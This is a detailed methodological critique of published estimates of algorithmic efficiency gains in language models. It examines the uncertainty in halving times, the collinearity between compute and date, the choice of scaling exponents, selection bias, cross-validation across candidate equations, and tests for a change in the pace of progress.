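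Medical researchers have the same problem with the number needed to treat, which is the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit. It is the reciprocal of the difference in success rates. *NNTs and NNHs* gives the example of physiotherapy for sprained ankles, which raised the share of good recoveries by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −3 to 15. The number needed to treat is 16.7, but its interval runs from one patient harmed in every 33.3, through infinity, to one helped in every 6.7. *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer* reports that Altman and colleagues recommended including the infinity in such intervals and labelling the two directions. In that notation, the halving-time interval above would be "doubling time 24 months to ∞ to halving time 4.8 months". This is accurate but clumsy, and the difference in percentage points is easier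 to read.

### The interval as yearly and nine-year gains

The same argument favours reporting algorithmic progress as halvings per year or as a yearly factor. Slight progress and slight regress are then neighbours, and zero is an ordinary value. When every refit shows progress, the choice of unit does not affect which refits fall inside a percentile interval, so readers can convert the bounds directly. The March 2024 estimate from the preferred model becomes:

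| | Fast end | Median | Slow end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time | 4.5 months | 8.4 months | 14.3 months |
| Halvings per year | 2.67 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| Yearly reduction in required compute | 6.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Reduction over nine years | 17 million-fold | 7,400-fold | 190-fold |

The interval is still lopsided when expressed in halvings per year, with the fast end 1.24 above the median and the slow end 0.59 below it. The rate is built from ratios, α_year/α_param and β_year/β_data, so resamples with small scaling exponents produce very high rates. This is a milder problem than dividing by the time trends, because the exponents are clearly different from zero and the time trends are not.

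The estimate looks much more uncertain in some units than in others. The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 3 in months and 3.5 in yearly gains, but by about 90,000 in the total gain over nine years. Over that period, even a small change in the central estimate matters. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues quote for 2014 to 2023 corresponds to a halving time of about 7.5 months, and is three times the gain that a halving time of 8.4 months would give.

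The pooled interval of 2 to 22 months that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS implies a nine-year efficiency gain of between about 30-fold and 18 quadrillion-fold. The upper figure is not credible. Physical compute for language models grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, so algorithms would have had to contribute some 18 billion times as much as hardware and spending combined. The bootstrap does not exclude implausible values, so readers have good reason to give the fastest halving times little weight.

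## Why is it hard to separate better algorithms from larger training runs?

Between 2012 and 2023, developers adopted newer algorithms while also doubling training compute about every six months. Comparing a typical model from 2016 with one from 2022 therefore shows the combined effect of both changes, but not how much each contributed. Publication date and scale rise together so closely that a regression cannot estimate their separate effects precisely, a problem statisticians call collinearity. Ho and colleagues list this correlation among the limitations of their study.

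### The split in a simplified model

A simpler equation shows why this matters so much for a halving time. Replace parameters and data with training compute C, leave out the irreducible loss, and suppose that

ln L = constant − b ln C − gt

Here b is the scaling exponent for compute, t is time in years, and g is the yearly fall in log loss that comes from better algorithms at fixed compute. If ln C grows by k each year, log loss falls each year by a total of

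s = bk + g

A plot of loss against date is enough to estimate s. To find the part that comes from algorithms, g = s − bk, a researcher also needs b. Halving compute raises log loss by b ln 2, and T years of algorithmic progress lower it by gT. Setting these equal gives the halving time:

T = b ln 2 / (s − bk)

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose log loss falls by 0.12 a year, so that loss falls by about 11%, and compute doubles every six months, so that k = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386.

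| Scaling exponent b | Yearly fall due to compute | Yearly fall due to algorithms | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.055 (46%) | 0.065 (54%) | 5.2 months |
| 0.05 | 0.069 (58%) | 0.051 (42%) | 8.2 months |
| 0.06 | 0.083 (69%) | 0.037 (31%) | 13.6 months |

Changing the exponent by a fifth in either direction moves the estimated halving time across most of the published range of 5 to 14 months. An error of that size would not be unusual, since the 95% interval for the data exponent alone was 0.023 to 0.062 in the March 2024 fit.

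The halving time is so sensitive to the exponent b because b enters the formula twice. If b is larger, growth in compute accounts for more of the fall in loss, which leaves less for algorithms. A larger b also means that less additional compute is needed to produce any given fall in loss. Around b = 0.05, a 1% error in b changes the halving time by about 2.4%. At b = 0.087, growth in compute would account for the whole improvement and the halving time would be infinite.

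The halving time T depends on s and b only through their ratio, since dividing the top and bottom of the formula by b gives T = ln 2/(s/b − k). With s = 0.06 and exponents of 0.02, 0.025 and 0.03, the three halving times would match those in the table.

If every model lay exactly on the compute trend, all three rows would fit the data equally well. Real models scatter around the trend, so a regression can estimate b, but imprecisely. The standard error of b is proportional to 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between log compute and date. A correlation of 0.9 makes the standard error 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation.

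*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits an equation of this kind to a general capability score instead of loss. It estimates an efficiency gain of about 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. According to the paper, the correlation makes it hard to tell whether algorithms or compute contributed more. Two other methods in the paper gave broadly similar results, which lends the estimate some support.

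Which factor appears to have mattered more also depends on the exponents. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of performance gains to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. They use Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over the possible orders of adding the factors. In the conference version, they describe the shares for individual pairs of models as illustrative, because these shares come from the point estimates alone.

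### Scaling exponents from other studies

If researchers agreed on the exponent relating loss to training compute, they could take it from another study and use it to separate the gains from better algorithms and larger training runs. Ho and colleagues report that loss falls roughly as C^(−1/20), where C is compute, which gives an exponent of 0.05. They compare this with about 0.048 from Kaplan and colleagues and about 0.3 from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose equation they had adapted.

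These figures do not all measure the same thing. The 0.3 is roughly the exponent for parameters or for data taken separately. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* sets out, when a developer divides compute optimally between the two, the reducible loss L − E falls in proportion to C^(−γ), where

γ = αβ/(α + β)

This gives 0.155 with the original Chinchilla coefficients and 0.178 with the corrected ones. The same formula gives 0.025 for the March fit of Ho and colleagues, half the 1/20 they state, which is closer to the average of their parameter and data exponents. The slip does not affect the published halving times, which come directly from the fitted coefficients.

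| Fit | Irreducible loss | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | None | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, corrected | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | None | 0.068 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Ho and colleagues, conference | None | 0.083 | 0.030 | 0.022 |

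The first row uses the 0.050 that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives for compute-efficient training, rather than 0.048.

Even the compute exponents in the last column are not directly comparable. Without an irreducible loss, the exponent describes the percentage fall in the whole loss. With one, it describes the percentage fall in only the part that scaling can remove. If the reducible loss falls with exponent γ, the whole loss falls at a local rate of

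γ × (L − E)/L

This rate shrinks as the loss approaches E, so the total loss follows a curve on logarithmic axes. A fit without E is a straight line through that curve.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits scaling laws to six Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the irreducible loss changed the parameter exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all studies that fit compute scaling without an irreducible loss report an exponent of about 0.05. This agreement suggests that much of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results comes from the form of the equation. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* adds that Kaplan and colleagues used smaller models and did not count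 the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model.

Ho and colleagues give a related explanation for why they cannot distinguish the exponents using their data. They plotted the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws together and found that the curves diverge below about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and above 10²², but have similar slopes in between. Most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, which is largely the range where the slopes are similar.

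The corrected Chinchilla coefficients support this. The predicted best achievable loss falls from about 3.79 nats at the lower end of that range to 2.14 at the upper end. The average exponent for the whole loss is therefore 0.056, which is close to Kaplan's value even though γ is 0.178. The local exponent drops from 0.093 to 0.027 over the same range. Because later models tend to be larger, an equation with one constant exponent would underestimate how much scale contributed to early improvement and overestimate how much it contributed to recent improvement.

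Ho and colleagues doubt that their exponents are low because their equation omits the irreducible loss, since adding that term hardly changed the exponents. This is a weak test, because the extended fit put the irreducible loss on WikiText-103 at about zero (95% interval −0.006 to 0.250), which makes the extended equation almost identical to the original. The Chinchilla fits, on a different body of text, put the irreducible loss at 1.7 to 1.8 nats.

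### When better laboratories also train larger models

A regression estimates the exponent from models that are unusually large or small for their date. The augmented scaling law assumes that models published on the same day are equally advanced, so it attributes the whole gap in loss between a large one and a small one to scale.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the scaling exponent can be biased because laboratories decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms perform, for instance in small experiments. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from algorithms to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. The correlation could also be negative, since a laboratory that already leads because of its algorithms has less reason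 to pay for a huge dataset. The fit would then overestimate algorithmic progress.

To see how large the bias might be, Whitfill simulated losses using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. He set the true growth in data efficiency at 45% a year in natural-log units, so the data required halved about every 18 months, and gave each model an unobserved algorithmic advantage or disadvantage. When this advantage correlated at 0.5 with log dataset size, the regression estimated growth of 16.5% a year, a halving time of about 50 months. With a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93% a year, a halving time of about 9 months. The size of the bias depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

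Whitfill also suggests that the published rate of progress may be about nine times too fast. The rate is β_year divided by the data exponent, which is 0.04 in Ho and colleagues but around 0.37 in controlled experiments. He calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

The ninefold figure does not hold up, because it changes the exponent while leaving β_year as it was. In Whitfill's own equations, selection bias moves credit between scale and date but leaves the total yearly fall unchanged. Raising the exponent from 0.04 to 0.37 must therefore lower β_year from 0.036 to

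0.036 − 0.33k_D

where k_D is the yearly growth rate of datasets in natural-log units. The result is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that, from the 929,000 words of Penn Treebank to the 1.4 trillion tokens behind Chinchilla. Taken literally, the experimental exponent would mean that algorithms had been getting worse. A likelier explanation is that 0.37 describes the reducible loss and 0.04 the whole loss.

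Whitfill's main objection does not depend on the ninefold figure. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepted that the bias could go in either direction and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The bootstrap interval does not include this bias or other systematic errors.

### The same problem in economics

Economists have long tried to measure how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise. This is difficult because technology also changes over the decades in which wages rise relative to the cost of machinery. If firms end up with more machines per worker, they may have responded to wages, or new technology may have favoured machines. In 1978 Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that time series of output, inputs and marginal products alone cannot separate these explanations.

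Many later studies assume that technology changes at a constant rate and add a time trend to the regression. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, object that this response to the problem "simply assumes it away". *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* applied a more elaborate model of this type to Canadian data and could identify neither the ease of substitution nor the direction of technical change.

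The augmented scaling law relies on a similar assumption, with algorithms in place of technology.

Learning curves, which relate the cost of a product to the total number of units ever made, raise a simpler version of the problem. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 20%, and cumulative output doubles every two years, then costs fall by 20% every two years. A model in which costs depend only on time fits that data just as well. The two models predict different costs only when cumulative output starts to grow faster or slower.

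### Ways to break the link

Economists get around the impossibility result by looking for price changes unrelated to technology, and researchers who study language models similarly need changes in scale unrelated to the quality of algorithms.

Researchers could try to separate the two by training small models with new methods. Using a 2023 method on a 2016 compute budget would be informative because it is far from the historical trend. But the savings may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older recurrent design, in controlled experiments. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Small tests would therefore understate what the transformer saves in a large training run.

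Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses projections from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate a halving time of about 7 months when compute grows as it did historically, but about 13 months when compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The 7-month figure is based on a projected total gain of 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. The current version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues accounts for a 3,360-fold gain up to 2023, so the exact halving times deserve little weight.

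Training old methods at modern scale would test the opposite case, but it would be expensive, and researchers have mostly extrapolated instead. Ho objects that Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and drew conclusions about efficiency at up to 10²³ FLOP. It is also unclear what counts as an old method at a scale its inventors never used. Gundlach and colleagues switched off dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly disabling parts of a network during training, because overfitting is minimal on large web datasets. This sensible choice materially lowered the LSTM's loss, but it applied later experience to the old design.

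A cheaper approach is to take the exponent from controlled experiments and estimate only the time trend from historical data. Within one set of experiments the algorithms stay the same, so gains from better methods cannot be mistaken for gains from scale. But the exponent would have to be very accurate. Kaplan and colleagues alone report exponents of 0.050 for compute-efficient training and 0.057 for training at a fixed batch size, which give halving times of 8.2 and 11.6 months in the illustrative example. The exponent may also vary between model designs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for LSTMs and transformers. The dataset of Ho and colleagues has 103 transformers and 127 other models, so no single experimental exponent is likely to suit all of them.

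Whitfill also suggests looking for an instrument, meaning something that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing their algorithms. He does not name one. A chip shortage that affected some laboratories more than others would probably not qualify, because a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, which would slow its progress on algorithms.

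## How much does the estimate move when the equation changes?

The estimated halving time also depends on the equation used. Ho and colleagues used cross-validation to compare 15 candidate equations, which differ in what improves over time and what varies between benchmarks.

### The candidate equations

Most of the candidates add a parameter penalty to a data penalty, as the augmented scaling law does, and set the irreducible loss to zero.

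Equations 1 to 3 use the same coefficients for every benchmark. In equation 1, better algorithms reduce both penalties, in equation 2 only the data penalty, and in equation 3 only the parameter penalty. Equations 7 to 9 repeat this pattern with separate constants A and B for each benchmark. Equation 7 is the preferred model. Equations 4 to 6 share the constants but let the time trends differ between benchmarks. Equation 10 has separate constants and trends, and equation 11 also has separate exponents.

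Equation 12 replaces the two time trends with one common multiplier:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β) · e^(−g(Y − Y₀))

Ho and colleagues call it "Hicks-neutral", an economists' term for technical progress that favours no input over another. Equation 13 gives transformers their own scaling exponents. The halving time depends on the ratio of trend to exponent, so this equation produces one halving time for transformers and another for older designs. Equations 14 and 15 let the exponents change over time.

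A few other equations serve only as comparisons. Equations 16 and 17 include no algorithmic progress, and equation 18 replaces parameters and data with total compute. The table gives each equation's best score across the six regularization strengths. Lower scores are better.

| Equation | Time trends | What varies between benchmarks | Coefficients | March 2024 | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
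| 1 | Parameters and data | Nothing | 6 | 0.0523 | 0.0476 |
| 2 | Data | Nothing | 5 | 0.0537 | 0.0505 |
| 3 | Parameters | Nothing | 5 | 0.0522 | 0.0473 |
| 4 | Parameters and data | Parameter trend | 8 | 0.0511 | 0.0462 |
| 5 | Parameters and data | Data trend | 8 | 0.0500 | 0.0446 |
| 6 | Parameters and data | Both trends | 10 | 0.0502 | 0.0452 |
| 7 (preferred) | Parameters and data | Constants | 10 | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
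| 8 | Data | Constants | 9 | 0.0487 | 0.0467 |
| 9 | Parameters | Constants | 9 | 0.0493 | 0.0461 |
| 10 | Parameters and data | Constants and both trends | 14 | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| 11 | Parameters and data | Everything | 18 | 0.0510 | 0.0440 |
| 12 | One common multiplier | Constants | 9 | 0.0490 | 0.0457 |
| 13 | Parameters and data, with separate exponents for transformers | Constants | 12 | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
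| 14 | Only through changing exponents | Constants | 10 | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| 15 | Parameters and data, plus changing exponents | Constants | 12 | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
| 16 | None | Constants | 8 | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| 17 | None, with separate exponents for transformers | Constants | 10 | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |
| 18 | Compute only | Constants | 5 | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |

A summary grid in the paper describes some of the candidates differently. The table follows the full equations.

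### What the scores measure

A cross-validation score is the average squared prediction error over all n language models i:

score = (1/n) · Σ (actual loss of i − loss predicted without i)²

Leaving the model out keeps a flexible equation from scoring well by overfitting the data. Equation 11, for example, has 18 coefficients. Without regularization, it scores 0.144 in the conference version, about three times worse than the preferred model. Even the weakest penalty on large coefficients lowers its score to 0.046.

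The square root of a score is a typical error in nats. A score of 0.048 corresponds to about 0.22 nats, so the predicted perplexity is typically around 24% too high or 20% too low. Without any time trend, the error is about 0.25 nats. Adding the two trends to equation 16 gives the preferred model and cuts the squared error by about a quarter. This is good evidence that later models do better at the same scale, but it does not show how much the required compute fell.

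Most of the candidate equations differ by much less, and chance affects these differences. If the errors are roughly normal, an average of 190 squared errors near 0.048 has a standard error of about 0.005. The comparison between two equations is more precise than that because both are tested on the same unusual models, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate how much more precise.

The ranking also changed after Ho and colleagues corrected the data. The preferred model fell from second of the 15 candidates in March to eleventh in the conference version, while equation 13 rose from eighth to second and equation 11 from tenth to third. A plot in the conference version that orders the equations by score puts the preferred model fifth, which does not match the published scores.

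Leaving out one language model at a time is also an easier test than predicting models from a new paper, because up to two other models from the left-out model's paper remain in the fit, and their errors tend to resemble its error. A stricter test would leave out whole papers.

### The reasons for keeping the preferred model

Equation 10 had the best score in both versions, but Ho and colleagues kept equation 7 because it "performs essentially as well", has fewer coefficients and gives a single rate of progress instead of one for each benchmark.

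The claim of similar performance was true in March, when Ho and colleagues reported scores of 0.0486 and 0.0485. The conference version repeats the claim, but it is now hard to support because the scores are about 0.048 and 0.042, with equation 10's squared error about 13% lower. The conference version also still describes the preferred model as outperforming equations 13 to 15, although equation 13 now has the better score at every regularization strength.

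The single-rate equation has a slightly stronger case on simplicity than Ho and colleagues give it. They put the difference at two coefficients, but the full equations have 10 and 14. The strongest reason to prefer it is probably that it gives one halving time for language models, whereas getting one from equation 10 requires deciding how to weight three benchmarks. This reason does not depend on the scores, but it is a matter of convenience and does not make the single-rate equation more accurate.

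The regularization strength also seems to be left over from the first version. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues describe their core model as equation 7 with a strength of 0.0025. That was the model's best setting in March, but it is the worst of the six on the corrected data. The difference is small, so the strength probably matters less than the choice of equation.

### Why good predictions do not fix the halving time

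In comments published by MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, a researcher praised the study for using extensive cross-validation to select an equation with strong predictive performance. Strong predictive performance is a sensible requirement, but it does not settle the halving time, because very different halving times can yield almost the same predictions.

In the simplified compute model from the previous section, exponents of 0.04 and 0.06 gave halving times of 5.2 and 13.6 months. Even for a language model trained with ten times the usual compute for its date, the losses predicted with the two exponents differ by 4.7%, or 0.14 nats at a loss of 3, which is less than the typical prediction error of 0.22 nats. Cross-validation can therefore distinguish the two exponents only if the data include many such unusual models.

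The candidates themselves provide a more direct example. Three of them are special cases of the preferred model:

- Equation 8 sets α_year to zero, so that all progress comes through data.
- Equation 9 sets β_year to zero, so that all progress comes through parameters.
- Equation 12 sets α_year equal to β_year, because multiplying the whole loss by a factor is the same as multiplying both penalties by it.

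In the conference version, all three predict at least as well as the preferred model, with scores of 0.0467, 0.0461 and 0.0457 compared with 0.0468. The preferred model attributes nearly all progress to data, but equation 9, which allows no progress in data, has a slightly better score.

These restrictions can lead to very different halving times. Suppose that the two penalties are equally large, which is roughly true of the smallest language models in the conference fit. The yearly fall in log loss is then the average of α_year and β_year, or 0.0185 with the published coefficients. Holding that fall and the exponents of 0.083 and 0.030 fixed gives:

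| Source of progress | α_year | β_year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0 | 0.037 | 6.7 months |
| Both, with equal trends | 0.0185 | 0.0185 | 9.9 months |
| Parameters only | 0.037 | 0 | 18.7 months |

The loss improves equally fast in each row. But the parameter exponent is almost three times the data exponent, so an improvement in the parameter penalty saves far less compute than an equal improvement in the data penalty. The trade-off between the two trends therefore only partly stabilizes the halving time. These figures are illustrative because a real refit would also change the exponents, and because Ho and colleagues show each equation's fitted halving time only in a plot.

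A change to the equation can also move the estimate in an unexpected direction. To measure the effect of the transformer, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by a constant below one. With this change, the halving time for the remaining progress, calculated from the coefficients, falls from 8.7 to 5.7 months in the March fit and from 6.6 to 3.4 months in the conference fit. One would expect it to rise, because crediting some of the improvement to the transformer should leave less for the time trends.

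The main cause is the data exponent, which falls from 0.040 to 0.029 in the March version and from 0.030 to 0.018 in the conference version. Dividing by a smaller exponent makes effective data appear to grow faster. Taken literally, the conference coefficients mean that each year of progress multiplies effective data by 18 and reduces effective parameters by a third. That is hard to believe as a description of language-model research, though the equation may still predict losses well.

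### Adding an irreducible loss

To check the effect of leaving out the irreducible loss E, Ho and colleagues added one for each benchmark and refitted the equation. The halving time barely changed:

| | March 2024, median and 95% interval | Conference, median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| With an irreducible loss | 8.8 months (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 months (2.4 to 10.8) |

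There is a good theoretical reason to expect some stability. Suppose the true relationship is

L = E + K · C^(−γ) · e^(−gt)

where K is a constant. Keeping the loss fixed means keeping the second term fixed, so the halving time is γ ln 2/g, whatever the value of E. Now suppose a researcher wrongly sets E to zero. This shrinks both the measured compute exponent and the measured time trend by a factor of about (L − E)/L, so the two errors cancel in the ratio. If γ and g are both 0.15 and 40% of the loss is reducible, the researcher finds 0.06 for each, and the halving time is 8.3 months either way.

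The cancellation is exact only at one level of loss, because the reducible share of the loss shrinks as models improve. The resulting curvature can be attributed partly to the time trend and partly to the exponents, because scale increases with date.

The published check provides little information about the size of this effect. In the conference fit, the estimated irreducible loss (E) is 0.000 nats on WikiText-103, 0.214 on Penn Treebank and −0.111 on WikiText-2. The true value cannot be negative, because cross-entropy is never below zero. Regularization may be pulling the estimates towards zero. With E so small, the similar halving time is unsurprising.

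A more demanding check would be to fix E, the irreducible loss, at several plausible positive values and refit the other coefficients each time. The values of 1.7 to 1.8 from the Chinchilla fits may not be right here, because irreducible loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer divides it.

### The equation with compute alone

If the aim is a halving time for compute, the obvious equation uses compute directly. Ho and colleagues tried

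L = γ + K · (C/C₀)^(−α_compute) · e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀))

where γ is an irreducible loss, K is a constant that differs between benchmarks, and C₀ is a reference amount of compute. The halving time is then simply (α_compute/α_year) · ln 2, with no need to divide progress between parameters and data.

The resulting halving time was roughly 1 to 5 months, which means required compute falls 5-fold to 4,000-fold a year. The compute exponent was 0.004, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.012. At 0.004, a million times more compute would reduce the scalable part of the loss by only 5%, compared with 50% at the exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues. Ho and colleagues judged the result implausible and excluded the equation from their candidates, citing two theoretical arguments and its poor cross-validation score.

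The better theoretical argument for the Chinchilla equation is that parameters and data are complements, so a shortage of data limits what a larger model can achieve. The compute-only equation lacks this limit. It predicts the same loss for a model with one parameter trained on 10²⁴ tokens as for one with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens. Ho and colleagues concede that nobody trains models as extreme as the first, but the ratio of parameters to data in their dataset spans more than five orders of magnitude.

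Their own coefficients suggest this range is wide enough to matter. Suppose a model has a parameter penalty and a data penalty of 1.5 nats each, for a total loss of 3. If the model were about 300 times larger and its dataset 300 times smaller, its compute would be the same, but the conference exponents give a loss of 2.7 nats. The opposite change gives 3.7. An equation that contains only compute predicts 3.0 in both cases, so real differences between models have to end up in the noise or in the estimated effect of the date.

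The other argument concerns the shape of the curves. With equal exponents and equal constants, the reducible loss in the Chinchilla equation is proportional to

(N^α + D^α)/(ND)^α

while in the compute-only equation it is proportional to

6^(−α)/(ND)^α

For the same α, the compute-only curve falls faster because its numerator stays constant while the other curve's numerator grows. The gap between the curves is smallest when α is small, and Ho and colleagues say this is why the fitted exponent is tiny.

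This explains only a modest reduction, because with equal exponents the compute exponent αβ/(α + β) is half the parameter exponent. The conference coefficients imply a compute exponent of about 0.022, which is more than five times the reported 0.004 and well above the upper end of its interval. A halved exponent would not distort the halving time anyway, because it correctly describes the effect of compute.

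Mismeasured compute may be another cause. In Ho and colleagues' equation, compute is 6ND, where D is the size of the dataset. Some of the papers they collected report 100 to 1,000 passes through the same data, so the actual training compute for those models was 100 to 1,000 times 6ND. Random errors in an explanatory variable usually pull its coefficient towards zero, which here would make progress look too fast.

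### A score that no longer supports the text

In the March version, the compute-only equation had a cross-validation score of about 0.72, roughly 15 times worse than the preferred model's. Ho and colleagues described it as "far worse than any of the other models that we consider".

A score that bad suggests a failed fit more than a bad equation. The preferred model's R² of 0.91 and score of about 0.049 imply that the losses in the dataset have a variance of roughly 0.54, so predicting the average loss for every language model would score about 0.54. The compute-only equation gives that same constant prediction when its exponent and time trend are zero, so a working optimizer should not have done much worse on so many data points.

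The official conference PDF gives the same compute-only equation a score of about 0.055 at all six regularization strengths, but still describes it as far worse. That description is now wrong, because the equation scores better than both comparison equations without algorithmic progress, which reach 0.063 and 0.057 at best. It scores worse than all 15 candidates when each uses its best regularization strength, but the preferred model scores 0.047, which means typical errors of 0.216 nats for that model and 0.235 for the compute-only equation. The compute-only equation also has about half as many coefficients as the preferred model.

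The exponent of 0.004 and its interval are also the same in both versions, although the data changed. The conference paper gives 90% intervals for most of its other coefficients but a 95% interval for this one, as the March version did. So the exponent, and perhaps the range of 1 to 5 months, may come from the fit that failed.

The main remaining reason to exclude the equation is that parameters and data are complementary. That reason is sound, and the equation's somewhat worse predictions support it. But the range of 1 to 5 months is weak evidence that progress is very fast or that compute-based equations give absurd answers. Ho and colleagues have published their code and data, so another researcher could refit the equation, ideally with a measure of compute that includes every pass through the data.

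### Two sigmoids in the vision study

The earlier study of image classifiers shows how an equation can use compute directly and still respect the limits of data. Erdil and Besiroglu modelled accuracy P, the share of test images for which a classifier's first guess is correct, as a product:

P = σ(c) · σ(d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its two inputs describe effective compute and effective data on a logarithmic scale:

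c = α₁ + α_Year · (Year − 2012) + α_compute · ln(compute)

d = β₁ + β_Year · (Year − 2012) + β_data · ln(images)

Compute and the number of training images are measured relative to AlexNet, which used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images. The fit allows for random error in the log-odds of P, ln(P/(1 − P)), so that predictions stay between 0 and 1.

For AlexNet in 2012, both logarithms are zero. The estimates α₁ = 0.889 and β₁ = 1.783 give σ(c) = 0.71 and σ(d) = 0.86, so the predicted accuracy is 0.61, close to the actual value of about 0.63. Ten times more compute would raise the prediction to 0.66. No amount of compute could raise it above 0.86, the value of the data factor, without more images or better use of them.

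When c and d are large, σ(x) is approximately 1 − e^(−x), and the error rate becomes

1 − P ≈ A/compute^α_compute + B/images^β_data

with A and B shrinking over time. This has the same form as the augmented scaling law, except that compute replaces the number of parameters. Erdil and Besiroglu made the replacement because it fitted better. The approximation is poor for early classifiers, however. For AlexNet's compute factor it gives 0.59 instead of 0.71.

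The two studies also measure progress differently. The vision study bases its halving time of about nine months on the compute trend alone, whereas Ho and colleagues add the growth of effective parameters and effective data. In the vision fit, the data trend is small and uncertain (0.019, with an interval of −0.036 to 0.089), and improvements in the use of compute explain 4 to 11 times as much of the gain in accuracy as improvements in the use of data. For language models, nearly all measured progress appears in the data term. The equations may create some of this contrast, because compute in the vision study already reflects model size and repeated passes through the images.

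Because of the ceiling, the halving time in the vision study also depends on the target accuracy, whereas the preferred model for language gives the same halving time at every level of loss. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84% and only 0.67 months for 88%. Close to the ceiling, further accuracy takes enormous amounts of compute, so even a slight improvement in the use of data saves a lot of it. They present these figures as a warning about measuring progress at a single threshold, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet's accuracy.

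None of the 90 combinations for language models pairs total compute with dataset size in this way. The search therefore does not show what halving time a compute-based equation would give if it included a limit from data.

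## What if progress was not a steady exponential?

The augmented scaling law assumes that efficiency improves by the same percentage every year and at every scale. A halving time of eight months, for example, means that required compute falls 2.8-fold each year, both for a training run of 10¹⁷ FLOP and for one of 10²³. The calculation produces a halving time even if neither assumption is true. Suppose that a single innovation in 2017 cut required compute 1,000-fold and that nothing else improved between 2014 and 2023. The average halving time over those nine years would be about 11 months, although efficiency never improved at that pace.

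### A separate constant for each year

The most flexible alternative replaces the trend with a dummy variable for each year. In the vision study, the term α_Year · (Year − 2012) would become a list of constants, one per year, which could rise sharply in one year and not at all in the next. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred this, but they had too few image classifiers, most of them from later years. They describe choosing a constant rate as a trade-off between bias and variance, because it is biased if the true pace changed, but the yearly constants would have been too noisy to use. They warn against concluding that the pace was constant.

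The language data have the same problem. They contain about 190 models over twelve years, an average of 16 a year, and the typical prediction error is 0.22 nats. Even if researchers knew the effect of scale exactly, a constant estimated from one year's 16 models would have a standard error of 0.22/√16 = 0.055 nats. The difference between two such constants would have a standard error of 0.078 nats, while a year of progress lowers the loss by only about 0.1 nats. With four models a year, the standard error of the difference would be 0.16 nats, which is larger than the change. A single trend fitted to all 190 models is far more precise. If the publication dates have a standard deviation of 2.5 years, the trend's standard error is 0.22/(2.5 × √190), or about 0.006 nats a year.

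### A single break

Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress changed once. They let the halving time in their preferred model differ before and after a cutoff, using a dummy variable that is 0 for language models published before the cutoff and 1 for later ones. They tried the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. The median halving time was always shorter after the cutoff than before it, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that the test had too little statistical power to rule out smaller changes.

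A rough calculation suggests it could miss large changes too. The March 2024 interval of 0.84 to 2.67 halvings a year corresponds to a standard error of about 0.47. In a simple regression, a trend fitted to half the models over half the period has a standard error 2√2 times as large, or about 1.3. The difference between two such trends has a standard error of about 1.9. If the pace had tripled from one halving a year to three, the difference would be only about one standard error.

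The 2017 result is therefore hard to interpret. The transformer appeared that year, which could explain a real acceleration, but the data before 2017 are sparse, so the earlier halving time depends on few models. The results for all five cutoffs agree in direction, but this adds little evidence because the tests use the same models.

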